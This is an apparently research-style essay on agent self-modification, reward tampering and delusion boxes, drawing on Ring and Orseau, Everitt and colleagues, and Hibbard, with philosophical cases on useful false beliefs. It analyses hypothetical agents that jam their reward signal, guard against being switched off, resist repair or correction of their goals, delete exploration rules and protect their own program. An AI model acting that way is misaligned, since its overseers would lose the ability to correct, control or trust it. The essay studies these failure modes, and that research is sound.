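In the comments, a reader objected that Agent 2 would always try to acquire goals that are easy to satisfy. Readers also discussed a game that shows what Agent 1 gets wrong. The agent sends A or B on each of two moves, and between them a program rewrites its payoffs.

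| Moves | Payoff at the start | Payoff after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | -1 |
| A, then B | -1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

Agent 1 sends A and expects to send A again for 10. By the second move its payoffs have changed, so it sends B, and A followed by B is the worst result by its original payoffs. Agent 2 also sends A first, because it expects the new payoff of 10. An agent that judges by its original payoffs but foresees its later choice sends B first, knowing that it will then send B again and get 1.

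One reader tried to write a general rule for this last agent. Heinisch replied that the formula only described Agent 2 again, and together they corrected it to produce Agent 4. Agent 4 uses its later utility functions to predict what it will do and its present one to judge whether that would be good, so it refuses a gambit that is good only by the standard of the new goal. The reader described it as a set of agents, one for each utility function, playing a game against one another. Agent 4 follows the realistic rule, but it was not the first example. Everitt and colleagues find equivalent value functions in Orseau and Ring's 2011 paper and Hibbard's 2012 paper.

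A realistic agent may still accept a Simpleton Gambit if its current utility function favours the offer. LessWrong's short encyclopedia entry *Simpleton Gambit* describes the offer as a reward larger than anything else the agent could obtain, and concludes that a utility maximiser would accept. This is consistent with the realistic rule, since becoming a simpleton is the best plan if the utility function counts only reward and the reward really will arrive. The entry adds that an agent that wrongly believes it faces the gambit will end up with very little, because it can no longer act. An agent that considers the effects of changing itself can therefore still choose badly if its beliefs about those effects are false.

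### Maximising a function or maximising its output

Another reader told Heinisch that none of this could work. The reader argued that any machine that selects behaviour has to compute a measure of how good each option is, and that its goal is by definition to make that measure large. It will therefore alter the measure once it is physically able to and has learned that this works. On this view, humans don't do this only because their skulls keep the hardware out of reach and most have never tried.

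Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, answers this argument by distinguishing agents that maximise a function from agents that maximise the output of the module that holds the function. The first kind predicts what the world would be like under each plan, scores each prediction with its current function, and picks the plan with the highest score. The second kind predicts what number the module would output after each plan, and picks the plan with the highest number.

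While the module works properly, both agents choose the same plans. They differ when a plan would change the module. A chess agent of the first kind uses its present function to evaluate a future in which it loses every game, and gets a low score. An agent of the second kind predicts that the altered module will output a 1, so it rates the plan highly. The reader's argument is correct about this second agent. The first agent also computes a measure, but it isn't trying to predict and increase that measure.

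The same distinction applies to forecasts. Suppose a robot stores its current estimate of expected utility, 4, in a memory location that it can edit to hold 10. One robot uses its forecast of 0.7 to work out what would happen after the edit and scores that outcome 1. Another robot predicts that the memory location will hold 10 after the edit, so it makes the edit. The hedonistic column of the robot's table describes this second robot.

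The two robots agree about an inspection. The location will hold 10 with probability 0.7 and 4 with probability 0.3, which averages 8.2, the same as the realistic score. We would expect this agreement if the estimate changes only because of evidence. With the random edit, the location still averages 8.2 but the realistic score is 1.9, so comparing the two scores reveals an edit that can't be detected from the average forecast alone.

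### Why an agent might corrupt its reward but not its forecasts

Much of the literature concerns agents that tamper with their reward, but an agent willing to do that might also corrupt other parts of itself, including its predictor. In an online discussion of reward hacking, one participant suggested that an AI that had seized control of its reward would try to take over its surroundings so that nobody could switch it off. Another replied that it would be much easier for the AI to edit its expectation operator, the part that averages over possible futures, so that it predicted it was certain to survive.

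Suppose a reward-maximising robot normally receives 4 a day. It can jam its reward signal at 10, but somebody may then notice and switch it off before any reward arrives. It estimates a 0.8 chance of staying on. It could also guard the door, which would raise the chance to 0.95, or overwrite the 0.8 in its memory with a 1 and leave the door unguarded.

| Plan | Expected reward by the present forecast | Expected reward as the robot will calculate it later |
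|---|---|---|
| Leave the signal alone | 4 | 4 |
| Jam the signal | 8 | 8 |
| Jam the signal and guard the door | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Jam the signal and write 1 | 8 | 10 |

A robot that uses its present forecast to choose its actions jams the signal and guards the door. It has no reason to edit the forecast, because becoming certain that it will survive doesn't make it more likely to survive. The edit may even make it less likely to survive, since a robot that expects no interference has no reason to guard the door.

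The robot maximises the expected value of its reward, and it uses its predictor to calculate that expectation. Reward is one of the things it predicts, so it can consider actions that would increase reward, including illegitimate ones. But a higher estimate has no value to the robot unless its designer has made its own later estimates part of what it tries to increase. An agent can therefore have a strong reason to corrupt its reward and none to corrupt its predictor, even if it doesn't value truth for its own sake.

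An agent that has tampered with its reward may need its predictor more than before. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau consider a reward-seeking agent that has a delusion box and can also lose its own program. They assume that the program can only be the original or a simpleton whose delusion box always gives 0, and that the agent still receives accurate information about the world alongside the falsified reward. The agent's best plan is to set its reward to 1 permanently. It then gets full reward exactly when its original program is intact, so it behaves like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its program. Ring and Orseau argue for this result but do not present it as a theorem, and it covers only the special case of an agent that already knows its environment. If they are right, such an agent would protect its predictor, because the predictor is part of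 its program.

Hibbard also points out that an agent can judge a proposed utility function by predicting what would happen if it adopted the function and how good that would be, but it can't judge a proposed predictor this way, because predicting the result already requires its current predictor. Judged by the robot's current forecast of 0.7, a predictor that gives 0.9 would cause it to cross when it shouldn't. The robot instead has to compare predictors by how well each explains its history. Hibbard treats this as ordinary learning, which the standard framework already includes.

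This seems slightly too strong for a machine with limited computing power. A robot might have good evidence that another program forecasts bridges better than its own does. It can then score installing that program the way it scores arranging an inspection, by how often it expects the program's forecasts to be right. But it would need evidence that the program is reliable, so it would have no reason to install one that always outputs 1, however pleasant the forecasts.

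Designers also have a reason, which doesn't apply to later forecasts, to let agents defer to their later goals. *Value learners & wireheading*, an online essay, describes a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to a customer who may be at home or at work. The drone gives equal weight to a utility function that favours home and one that favours work, and can find out where the customer is for a small cost. Its present mixture rates both destinations equally, so it sees no benefit in finding out. To behave sensibly, it has to judge the plan of finding out by the utility function it will have once it knows. The essay follows a design by Daniel Dewey in which the agent's history determines how its weights on utility functions change, and observes that this arrangement amounts to a single utility function on histories.

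An agent built this way but with cruder approximations might learn to manipulate the people who supply the updates. The essay suggests asking whether the agent would press a magic button that rewrote human brains. Forecasts don't raise this problem, because the inspection's value of 8.2 follows from the robot's present probabilities and what it would do after each result. The robot never has to treat a later forecast as correct just because it will come to hold that forecast.

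The asymmetry can fail in an agent that doesn't know which part of the world it is. Participants in the same online discussion imagined a robot that maximises the amount of blue its camera sees. The robot notices that a number in a computer program tends to be large when its reward is large. It takes the number for an ordinary feature of the environment, not realising that the program is its own and the number is its estimate of expected utility. Mistaking the correlation for a cause, it may set the number to a huge value in order to see more blue, and accidentally corrupt its own calculations. A robot that tried smaller changes first might discover the mistake, as long as those changes left it able to learn from the result.

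### What the realistic agent takes for granted

A realistic agent refuses to corrupt its predictor because it foresees what its altered self would do. The model of Everitt and colleagues assumes this foresight, since each action specifies which policy or utility function it installs. They regard learning about the consequences of self-modification as an important next step. Until a robot has learned that writing to a certain memory address changes its forecasts, the realistic rule does not protect it, and it treats the edit as an ignorant robot would. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* addresses part of this problem with agents that learn models of how they calculate future values.

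Reasoning about a successor as capable as oneself is difficult even in principle. *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies agents that approve a self-modification only if they can find a suitable proof about it. Paradoxes of self-reference limit how far a formal system can reason about itself. An agent with too much power to trust its successors may reason inconsistently and approve obviously bad changes, while one with too little can't approve even obviously good ones.

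Limited foresight also creates motives for self-modification that the theorem excludes. *Value learners & wireheading* considers an agent that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. If it looks ten steps ahead today, then tomorrow it will care about an eleventh step that it doesn't care about now. By today's standard, it does better to change itself so that it looks only nine steps ahead tomorrow, then eight, and so on. The discussion beneath the essay compares this to someone who cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan due after that. In two years the borrower will be worrying about repayment, so the best plan by the present standard includes a way to prevent that worry. The realistic rule works as intended only if the agent's standard stays the same from one step to the next, as it does with constant discounting.

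The agent also needs a sound predictor when it makes the choice. If a fault has already set the robot's forecast to 1, the robot expects a repair to lower its utility by 6, the difference between crossing and the detour, so it has an incentive of that size to prevent the repair. Under the realistic rule, the robot protects whatever forecast it has. Everitt and colleagues raise the corresponding problem for goals, where a realistic agent resists designers who want to correct a badly specified utility function.

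They also warn that a realistic agent may remove the routines that would improve its forecasts. Designers often make agents explore at random so that they don't get stuck with a wrong model of the world. Suppose a full inspection carries a penalty of 5, which lowers its value from 8.2 to 3.2, and a designer makes the robot inspect one bridge in ten. By the robot's forecast, this rule loses 0.08 per bridge on average, so a realistic robot would delete it if it could. The deletion is sensible if the forecast of 0.7 is about right for the bridges the robot meets, but if nearly all of them are safe, the robot has lost its best chance of finding that out.

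The theorem covers only modifications the agent chooses, and assumes that nothing else changes the agent. It also doesn't cover false inputs, so a chess agent that would never change its utility function might still reprogram the chessboard to report wins. Everitt and Hutter address that problem separately with their constraint on actions. Orseau and Ring treat an agent's memory as part of an environment that can modify it, and show that in certain environments only truly random behaviour is optimal.

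A realistic agent can take accidents into account if it foresees them, but it will still risk one when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. Suppose a rough track to the bridge carries a 10 percent chance of jolting the robot's forecast to 1 before it chooses its route. The jolt would turn a result worth 4 into one worth 1, so the expected loss is 0.3. If the rough track saves fuel worth 0.5, the robot should take it. After seven such journeys, the robot is more likely than not to have suffered a jolt. Once jolted, it will calculate realistically with a forecast of 1 and resist repair.

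## When an accurate agent would still prefer a false belief

A robot that follows the realistic rule refuses to change its prediction from 0.7 to 1, because the edit would only make it cross a bridge that it has good reason to avoid. But a false belief may also frighten off an enemy or steady the agent's nerves. An agent with accurate forecasts may then calculate that it would do better with inaccurate ones.

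### Beliefs that other people can read

Suppose a shopkeeper has 10 in her till and a robber can read her forecasts from her face. If they fight, her true chance of winning is 0.3. She loses nothing if she wins and 30 if she is beaten, counting her injuries, so her expected loss from fighting is 21. She would lose only 10 by handing over the money, so she would hand it over, and the robber, who can see this, robs her. If she thought her chance of winning was 0.9, she would expect to lose only 3 by fighting and would be ready to fight. A robber who doesn't want to get hurt would then leave her alone.

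Suppose that today, while her forecasts are accurate, she can choose whether to have the false belief tomorrow. If a fraction *q* of robbers attack anyway, her expected loss per robber is 21*q* with the false belief and 10 with the accurate one. She prefers the false belief as long as *q* is below 10/21, or about 0.48. Her calculation is correct. She foresees that she will sometimes get into a fight she will probably lose, and accepts this because the false belief deters the other robbers.

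She could also deter the robber without a false belief, by signing a contract to forfeit 15 whenever she hands over money. Giving in would then be worth −25 and fighting −21, so she would fight even with an accurate forecast, and any robber who knew about the contract would stay away. The contract also doesn't affect her other decisions, whereas wrongly believing that she wins nine fights in ten may lead her to start some. A commitment is therefore better than a false belief whenever the other party cares only about what the agent would do and can verify the commitment.

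Sometimes the other party cares about the belief itself. Konek and Levinstein's *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* discusses a case that the philosopher Hilary Greaves devised in 2013. Alice is up for promotion, and her insecure boss prefers people who lack confidence. If her credence (degree of belief) that she will be promoted is *x*, her chance of promotion is 1 − *x*. Alice can't fake a lack of confidence, so she will seem unconfident only if she is. If she cares only about the promotion, she does best with a credence of 0. The promotion is then certain, and her belief is completely wrong. The only credence that matches the resulting chance is 0.5, which gives her only an even chance of promotion. No contract would help, because the boss responds to her confidence rather than to anything she might do.

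The fault lies in an environment that rewards error, and in the assumption that a forecast affects the world only through its owner's actions. Neither woman's utility function is at fault, because there is nothing wrong with wanting to keep one's money or get promoted. Both women can still accurately predict what would follow from each belief they might adopt.

### Beliefs that improve performance

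Confidence can help an agent even when nobody else can observe it. *You should believe and desire what would be best* (Roth 2026) takes an example from William James in which a climber has to leap from a precipice. She will make the jump if she believes she can, but she will hesitate and fall if she believes she can't. Greaves has a graded version in which the chance of success equals the jumper's confidence. Konek and Levinstein point out that any degree of confidence then matches the chance of success. A jumper who wants to live should choose complete confidence, and the belief will be true once she has it.

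When an accurate agent becomes more confident, it becomes overconfident only if its performance improves by less than its confidence does. Suppose a climber clears gaps of a certain kind with probability 0.6 when her forecast is accurate and 0.75 when she is 90 percent confident. Clearing a gap is worth 10, falling is worth -20, and going round is worth 4. With an accurate forecast, she goes round whenever she can. At 90 percent confidence, she expects 7 from jumping, so she always jumps.

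| | Accurate climber | Overconfident climber |
|---|---|---|
| No way round | -2 | 2.5 |
| A way round | 4 | 2.5 |

Overconfidence gains her 4.5 at each gap that she has to jump and loses her 1.5 at each gap that she should have avoided. If a fraction *f* of the gaps have no way round, she is better off overconfident when

4.5 · f > 1.5 · (1 − f)

which holds if *f* is more than a quarter. The same comparison applies to any belief that improves performance. Its benefit comes from situations in which the agent would act the same way regardless, and its cost comes from situations in which it changes the agent's choice for the worse.

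Resolving to jump can't replace the confidence, because she has to jump anyway and the benefit comes from her steadier nerves. But a commitment can prevent most of the harm from the false belief. While her forecast is still accurate, she can mark on a map which gaps to go round, give the map to her climbing partner, and agree to follow her partner's directions. She then gets 2.5 where there is no way round and 4 where there is.

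The separation assumption fails here because the climber's body is part of the environment and responds to her forecast. If a robot's leg controller had the same problem and slowed down whenever the stored forecast was low, an engineer could give the controller a separate speed setting and leave the forecast accurate. People can't redesign themselves so easily, which may be why the examples of useful overconfidence are nearly all about people.

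### Utility functions that count expectations

People enjoy looking forward to good things and dread bad ones, so their beliefs about the future affect how well their lives go now. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, built an economic theory on this. They call the value that a person expects from her whole life, judged at a given time by her own beliefs, her felicity at that time. Her well-being is her felicity averaged over her life:

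W = E[ (1/T) · Σₜ Êₜ[U] ]

U is the utility of the whole life, T is the number of periods, and Êₜ is the average according to her beliefs at time *t*. The outer E uses the true probabilities. Optimal expectations are the beliefs that maximize W, given that she will act on them.

Suppose an investor can stake any fraction of her money on a bet that doubles the stake with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses it. Her utility is the logarithm of the money she ends up with. If she believes that the probability of winning is *p*, she maximizes her expected utility by staking the fraction 2*p* − 1. Her utility before the bet is what she expects to get, and her utility afterwards is what she actually gets.

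| Belief | Stake | Expected beforehand | Actual average | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.0201 | 0.0201 | 0.0201 |
| 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.0244 | 0.0199 | 0.0222 |
| 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.0291 | 0.0193 | 0.0242 |
| 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.222 | -0.112 | 0.055 |

Raising the belief from 0.60 to 0.61 increases the investor's anticipation by 0.0043 and lowers her actual result by only 0.0002. Doubling the error roughly doubles the gain but quadruples the loss. This is what Brunnermeier and Parker mean by a first-order gain at a second-order cost. Her actual result peaks at a stake of 0.20 and is almost flat near that peak, so a slightly wrong stake barely lowers it. Anticipation doesn't peak at the accurate belief, so even slight optimism increases it. Some optimism therefore always improves her well-being in this example. Well-being is highest at a belief of about 0.82, where she stakes more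 than three times as much as she should and loses on average.

Brunnermeier and Parker prove more generally that when an asset has a positive expected return, an investor with optimal expectations either holds more of it than an accurate investor would or bets against it. In one of their markets, the true probability of a good return is 0.75, yet 78 percent of the investors believe it is 0.82 and the other 22 percent believe it is 0.38. All the investors have the same preferences and evidence, and both beliefs give them the same well-being.

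Economists usually defend the assumption of accurate beliefs on the grounds that they lead to the best results, but Brunnermeier and Parker reply that this is right only if expectations don't affect present happiness. If well-being depended only on felicity in the last period, accurate beliefs would be optimal, as they are in the table's column of actual results. Brunnermeier and Parker think it is inconsistent to assume that people plan for the future but don't enjoy looking forward to it.

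Accurate competitors might drive optimists out of business. Brunnermeier and Parker answer that optimal expectations become more accurate as mistakes become more costly, and that many economic environments favour people who take more risk. This is not very reassuring for the bet in the table, because an investor who kept the belief of 0.82 and repeated the bet would typically lose about 11 percent of her money each time, while an accurate investor would gain about 2 percent.

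The investor's utility function gives her a motive for the false belief because it counts both her later estimate and the actual result. The hedonistic robot considered only the later estimate, and a realistic robot that cared only about the bridge would consider only the actual result. If the investor could choose her later belief while her present one was accurate, she would choose 0.82 even under the realistic rule, and the change would be harmless by her own utility function. Whether valuing expectations is a fault depends on whose utility function it is. Dread is a real harm to a patient waiting for surgery, but an engineer has no obvious reason to make a machine value its own expectations.

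Committing to a fixed stake would make the investor's belief less accurate. If she bound herself to stake exactly 0.20, optimism would do her no harm, and her well-being would be highest if she were certain of winning. This agrees with the theory's prediction that beliefs are least accurate where mistakes do the least harm.

### One false belief for ten accurate ones

Greaves's best-known case suggests that an agent that values accuracy above everything may still not keep its own beliefs accurate. Emily is walking in a garden and can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is *y*, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − *y*/2. Emily wants to minimize her total squared error over eleven propositions, one about each child.

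Whatever *y* is, her best credence that any one of the ten will come out is the actual chance, 1 − *y*/2. Her expected error is then

E(y) = (1 − y)² + 10 · (y/2) · (1 − y/2) = 1 + 3y − 1.5y²

If the agent believes what she sees, that there is a child in front of her, her credence *y* is 1. Her error is then 2.5, because she can only give each of the ten other children an even chance of coming out. If she persuades herself that there is no child in front of her, *y* is 0 and all ten come out, as she expects. Her error is then 1, the lowest possible. Philosophers call this gain in overall accuracy from adopting a false belief an epistemic bribe.

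In *Accuracy and the Imps*, Joyce and Weatherson (2019) argue that the bribe doesn't increase accuracy once we count all the false beliefs it requires. Someone who denies that the visible child is there also has to deny every conjunction of that proposition with one about another child, and all ten of those conjunctions are true. Averaged with equal weights over every proposition that can be built from the original eleven, Emily's squared error is 0.5 if she takes the bribe and about 0.25 if she doesn't.

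This answers the bribe as Greaves described it, but a bribe that required a smaller change in credence would still work. Suppose all ten children come out whenever Emily's credence that the visible child is there is 0.9 or less. Lowering it to 0.9 reduces her average error over the same propositions from about 0.25 to 0.005. Konek and Levinstein point out more generally that, for any measure of accuracy, someone can construct a case in which taking a bribe gives the best score.

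They themselves reply that an accuracy score can evaluate either a state of belief or the act of adopting it, and that rational belief depends only on the state. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the basket contains margarine, the man has made a mistake in his shopping if his list says butter, and the detective has made a mistake in his notes if they say butter. Beliefs are like the notes, so they are good when they fit the world, and they get no credit for changing the world to fit them.

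Suppose Emily has taken the bribe. Her evidence shows that there is a child in front of her, so she ought to regard a state with credence 1 in all eleven propositions as more accurate than her own. Konek and Levinstein therefore count her as epistemically irrational. But if she actually moved to that state, on average five of the ten children would stay indoors, and her expected error would rise from 1 to 5. Taking the bribe is therefore still her best option if all she wants is accuracy. They class this as practical rationality, like that of someone who gives his wife socks for her birthday along with a pill that makes her want socks.

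This reply still allows ordinary inquiry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* explains that norms based on accuracy apply mainly to states of belief but also to activities such as gathering evidence. When the robot inspects the bridge, it improves its accuracy by changing its forecast to fit the bridge, whereas Emily improves hers by changing where the children are.

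Roth objects that such a view has trouble with beliefs that undermine themselves. Suppose a man giving a job talk will finish on time only if he doesn't believe that he will. At present he doesn't believe it, so his evidence indicates that he will. If his evidence alone determines what he should believe, he should believe something that would become false as soon as he believed it. Konek and Levinstein discuss a version of Alice's case with the same structure. They conclude that any credence she adopts is irrational, and they attribute this to the world rather than to a fault in their theory. Roth prefers the view that people should believe what it would be best to believe, except that a belief doesn't count as better because it causes other good beliefs. This view rules out Emily's bribe but still permits the climber's confidence that she can make the leap.

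Some more realistic cases may resemble epistemic bribes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* mentions work in the philosophy of science on how science as a whole might succeed even if individual scientists are irrational. A chemist who overrates an unlikely theory may test it when nobody else would, and this may improve her colleagues' beliefs at the expense of her own.

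The separation assumption fails for Emily because her beliefs affect what the children do, so she can give up accuracy on one proposition to gain accuracy on ten others. She has a motive to do this because her utility function adds up accuracy over many propositions, and the gains on ten can make up for the loss on one. A predictor would have no such motive if an engineer used the same score only to grade its forecasts, and never as a goal for choosing actions.

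### Wanting a belief and having it

A bribe to believe that a bridge is safe is not evidence that the bridge is safe. Some philosophers conclude that such benefits are never reasons for a belief, only reasons to want the belief or to try to acquire it. The shopkeeper can accept this and still treat the value of deterring robbers as a reason to become confident, while using her record in fights to judge whether she would win. Konek and Levinstein likewise say that a man might have good evidence that his partner is cheating on him and still have good practical reason to adopt the opposite belief if he can. Roth asks whether it is any better to say that someone should choose to believe an obvious falsehood than to say that she should believe it. That is a fair question about the word "should", but neither answer would change what an agent able to edit itself would do, because the edit is an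 action that the agent chooses for its consequences.

A more practical objection is that nobody can believe things at will. Most people couldn't make themselves believe that the moon is made of cheese, even for a million dollars. Konek and Levinstein agree that people lack direct control over their credences, but think we can still evaluate adopting a credence as we evaluate an action. People can also change their beliefs indirectly, such as by avoiding bad news or spending time with admirers. Brunnermeier and Parker don't need belief to be voluntary. They suppose that hard-wired and subconscious processes produce the bias, and suggest that people may overrate good outcomes because they remember them better. They also describe a 1982 model by George Akerlof and William Dickens that is closer to a deliberate choice. In that model, workers with accurate beliefs choose an industry knowing that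 they will later play down its dangers and may then fail to invest in safety equipment.

A robot that can write to its own memory can easily change a forecast. Making the new belief last is harder, for both robots and people, and tends to require other false beliefs to protect it. A shopkeeper who remembers why she became confident will discount her confidence, and people may still see evidence that contradicts a false belief. Brunnermeier and Parker therefore assume that people don't know their beliefs may be biased, since otherwise they might work out the true probabilities. If a robot recalculates its forecasts from stored records, an edited forecast will survive only until the next calculation unless the robot also falsifies the records or alters the updating rule.

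That protection also makes the belief hard to give up once it stops being useful. Suppose the shopkeeper adopts her false confidence when 30 percent of robbers attack regardless, so that it costs her 6.3 per robber instead of 10. If the proportion later rises to 60 percent, the cost rises to 12.6. With an accurate forecast, she would see that she should now hand over the money. But she thinks a fight costs only 3, so she puts the cost of confidence at 1.8 per robber and sees no reason to change. If she had signed the contract instead, she would know the true cost and could let the contract lapse.

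## What particular utility functions lead an agent to do

The shopkeeper had a reason to change her forecast because a robber could read it. Even an agent that nobody is watching may have a reason to interfere with what it sees or believes, depending on whether its utility function scores its inputs or the world it thinks is producing them.

### Four agents and a delusion box

Ring and Orseau place their delusion box between the agent and the rest of the world. The box applies a function to each observation from the world before the agent receives it. At every step the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a program to the box. Until the agent changes this program, observations pass through unaltered.

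The program in the box is part of the agent's history, so the box doesn't fool a sound predictor, just as a photograph wouldn't if the agent had taped it over its own camera. Ring and Orseau compare four agents to see which would use the box anyway. All four predict and choose by the same rules, and they differ only in what they value and how they weigh the future.

| Agent | Utility at each step | Weight on the future | Uses the box? |
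|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward contained in the latest input | Equal for a fixed number of steps, then none | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its inputs meet the goal, which can happen only once | Halves with each step of delay | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 when it predicts its next input correctly | Equal for a fixed number of steps, then none | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the prior probability of its history | Only on one step, a fixed distance ahead | Not consistently |

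The reward-seeking agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, and can program the box to report a 1 at every step. Whether it does so depends on how confident it is that there is a box. Write P for the probability it gives to this, and r for the average reward it would get by leaving the box alone. If it tries to use the box, it gets 1 with probability P and at worst 0 otherwise, so trying is worth at least P. If it doesn't try, it gets r with probability P and at best 1 otherwise, so not trying is worth at most P · r + (1 − P). Trying is therefore better whenever

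P > P · r + (1 − P)

which rearranges to

P > 1 / (2 − r)

For an agent that averages 0.5 without the box, the threshold is 0.67. For one that averages 0.9, it is 0.91.

A real agent would probably use the box sooner, since the derivation assumes the worst case for trying it. If the agent expects the average reward r whether or not there is a box, it should try as soon as P exceeds r. If a failed attempt doesn't reduce its reward, any probability above zero is enough. A higher reward for honest work raises the threshold, but the threshold stays below 1 unless honest work already earns the maximum. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to raise P to the required level.

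The goal-seeking agent uses the box much more readily because it values earlier success more. Suppose its goal is to receive three images in a row of the far bank of the river. The box can supply them in three steps, while crossing the river takes ten. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so the faked success is worth 2⁻³ and the real one 2⁻¹⁰. The agent uses the box once P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, which is less than 1 percent. It would not have this reason to use the box if faking the images took as long as crossing the river.

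The prediction-seeking agent is the most relevant to whether prediction can be kept separate from utility, because it values correct prediction for its own sake. Each mistake rules out at least half the weight of the hypotheses that still fit its history. If it started by giving the true world a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, it may make about 1,000 mistakes before learning that world. But it can find out that there is a box without learning the whole world. If all the worlds with a box started with a combined probability of 2⁻²⁰, about 20 mistakes would be enough. The agent can then program the box to output only zeros and predict every input correctly from then on.

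This agent predicts its inputs perfectly, but it has overwritten them, so they no longer carry any information about the world. The goal-seeking agent also has to overwrite what it sees. The reward-seeking agent can falsify only its reward and keep learning about the world from the rest of its input. Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent with a human drug user, but point out that it doesn't lose its ability to reason.

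The knowledge-seeking agent wants a history that was improbable beforehand, since such a history rules out many hypotheses about the world. Suppose it considers four equally likely worlds, each of which would send a different pair of inputs over the next two steps. If the agent observes the real inputs, it will receive a pair that had a probability of 1/4, for a utility of −1/4. If it programs the box to output zeros, it already knows what it will receive, so the pair has a probability of 1 and the utility is −1. The agent could still use the box in ways that lose no information, such as swapping 0s and 1s, which may be why Ring and Orseau claim only that it won't use the box consistently.

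Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs, and the arguments vary in strength. The one about reward is close to a proof. The one about knowledge covers an agent that already knows its environment, and they merely expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

### When the world can alter the agent's code

None of these agents loses anything by using the box as long as its program cannot be changed. Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the program. For comparison, they define a *survival agent*, whose utility is 1 at each step if its code is identical to the original and 0 otherwise. In their special case, a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves just like the survival agent.

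An agent that values only its own survival may stop learning. Suppose one of its two actions is safe, and the other deletes its program for one step and then restores it. Once the agent considers the deletion likely enough, it will never try the second action again. If that action later becomes harmless, or even useful, the agent won't find out.

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents need to see the world to stay safe but have to hide it from themselves to get their utility. A goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box for as long as it needs. It might also pursue the real goal if that is no more dangerous. A prediction-seeking agent can live longer by learning about dangers, but will make prediction errors while it learns. Ring and Orseau think it may find the box quite appealing.

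The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its program, because a simpleton can't choose informative actions. But it gets no utility from survival alone, so it can't be reduced to a survival agent. It becomes more cautious and keeps investigating. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

Hibbard objects that the knowledge-seeking agent's utility function is very specialised, whereas people want to build agents for many purposes. This seems right. Another problem with the recommendation is that an agent that wants to be surprised by the world doesn't necessarily care what happens there. It would rather watch an unpredictable disaster than a quiet street. Ring and Orseau show that this agent behaves as its designers specified, but not that it behaves well.

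### Utility computed from a learned model

Hibbard wanted to give an agent ordinary goals without giving it a reason to delude itself. He starts from his own motives. His dogs are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. He bases this on a mental model of the world that he inferred from past observations, rather than on what he can currently see or hear. Films don't change this model, because he knows they are make-believe and uses them to update a separate model of make-believe worlds.

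A model-based utility function works in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history. In Hibbard's version, this model is the single program *q* that maximises

P(h | q) · 2^(−|q|)

where P(h | q) is the probability that the program would produce the inputs in history *h* given the agent's actions, and |q| is the program's length. The agent therefore looks for a short program that explains what it has experienced. It then scores what is going on inside that program. The program may have gone through many different series of internal states, so the agent averages over them:

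u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Here *z* is a possible series of internal states and u_q is the score given to it.

The designer can't write u_q in advance, because the agent hasn't yet learned the program whose states u_q has to score. The designer can instead write a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and include photographs and anything else that would help identify him. The agent spends a training period learning about the world and then matches the description to some structure in its model.

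One of Hibbard's examples uses an abstract variable, which we can picture as a lamp. Every four steps, a coin toss determines whether the lamp stays on or off for the next four. The agent has a camera pointed at the lamp, and at each step it guesses whether the lamp will be on at the next step. It gets a utility of 1 if it guesses right and 0 if not. It can also replace the camera's picture with one of its own.

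If the agent watches the lamp, it can guess correctly on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other. Its average utility is

(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875

If the agent feeds itself pictures all the time, it can no longer follow the lamp, and its average utility falls to 0.5, so it leaves the camera alone. If utility depended on whether the guess matched the picture instead of the lamp, the agent would show itself a picture that matched its guess and score 1 every time.

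Hibbard's other example shows that such a utility function can depend on something the agent can't observe directly. Three variables run through a repeating cycle with occasional random errors, and the agent can see only two of them. Two variables aren't enough to explain a cycle as long as the one the agent sees, so the shortest program that fits its history contains a third. The agent's utility depends on guessing this third variable, which requires it to keep watching the other two.

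The idea is that an agent with this kind of utility function needs accurate estimates of the things it cares about, and has to keep observing the world to get them. But Hibbard admits that if the world is deterministic, an agent that has learned an accurate model gains nothing from further observation. The lamp example has a mild version of the same problem, because the agent needs only one accurate observation after each coin toss. For the other three steps, it has no reason to prefer real observations to fake ones. Hibbard also acknowledges that he has two examples and not a proof about a broad class of agents.

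The approach also depends on the description matching exactly one thing in the learned model. In the three-variable example, the description "the variable that is not observed" works because the learned program contains only one such variable. If the program had none, the agent would fail or keep searching, and if it had two, the description would be ambiguous. Hibbard concludes that the method can't work in arbitrary environments but should work in the physical world, where designers know a good deal about what the agent will find.

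### Would the agent give up its utility function?

An agent whose utility function gives it no reason to delude itself might still replace that function with one that does. According to Hibbard's proposition, such an agent never changes its policy under the conditions he assumed, so it would not make this replacement.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some action, a different policy were worth strictly more than the agent's own. It would then be worth more after at least one possible next input. Both policies have the same utility at that point, so the advantage must come from what happens next. But the agent's own policy always picks the best available combination of an action and a successor policy, so the other policy can't do better from there.

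As Hibbard notes, the proposition isn't specific to model-based utility functions. It applies equally to a reward-seeking agent, which can use the delusion box without changing anything about itself. The model-based function stops an agent from using the box, and the proposition adds only that the agent will keep that function.

### The model as the new target

One objection is that the designer has only shifted the problem to the agent's model, which the agent may now alter. Majha and colleagues' cleaning robot, for example, edits its model to make itself believe the room is spotless.

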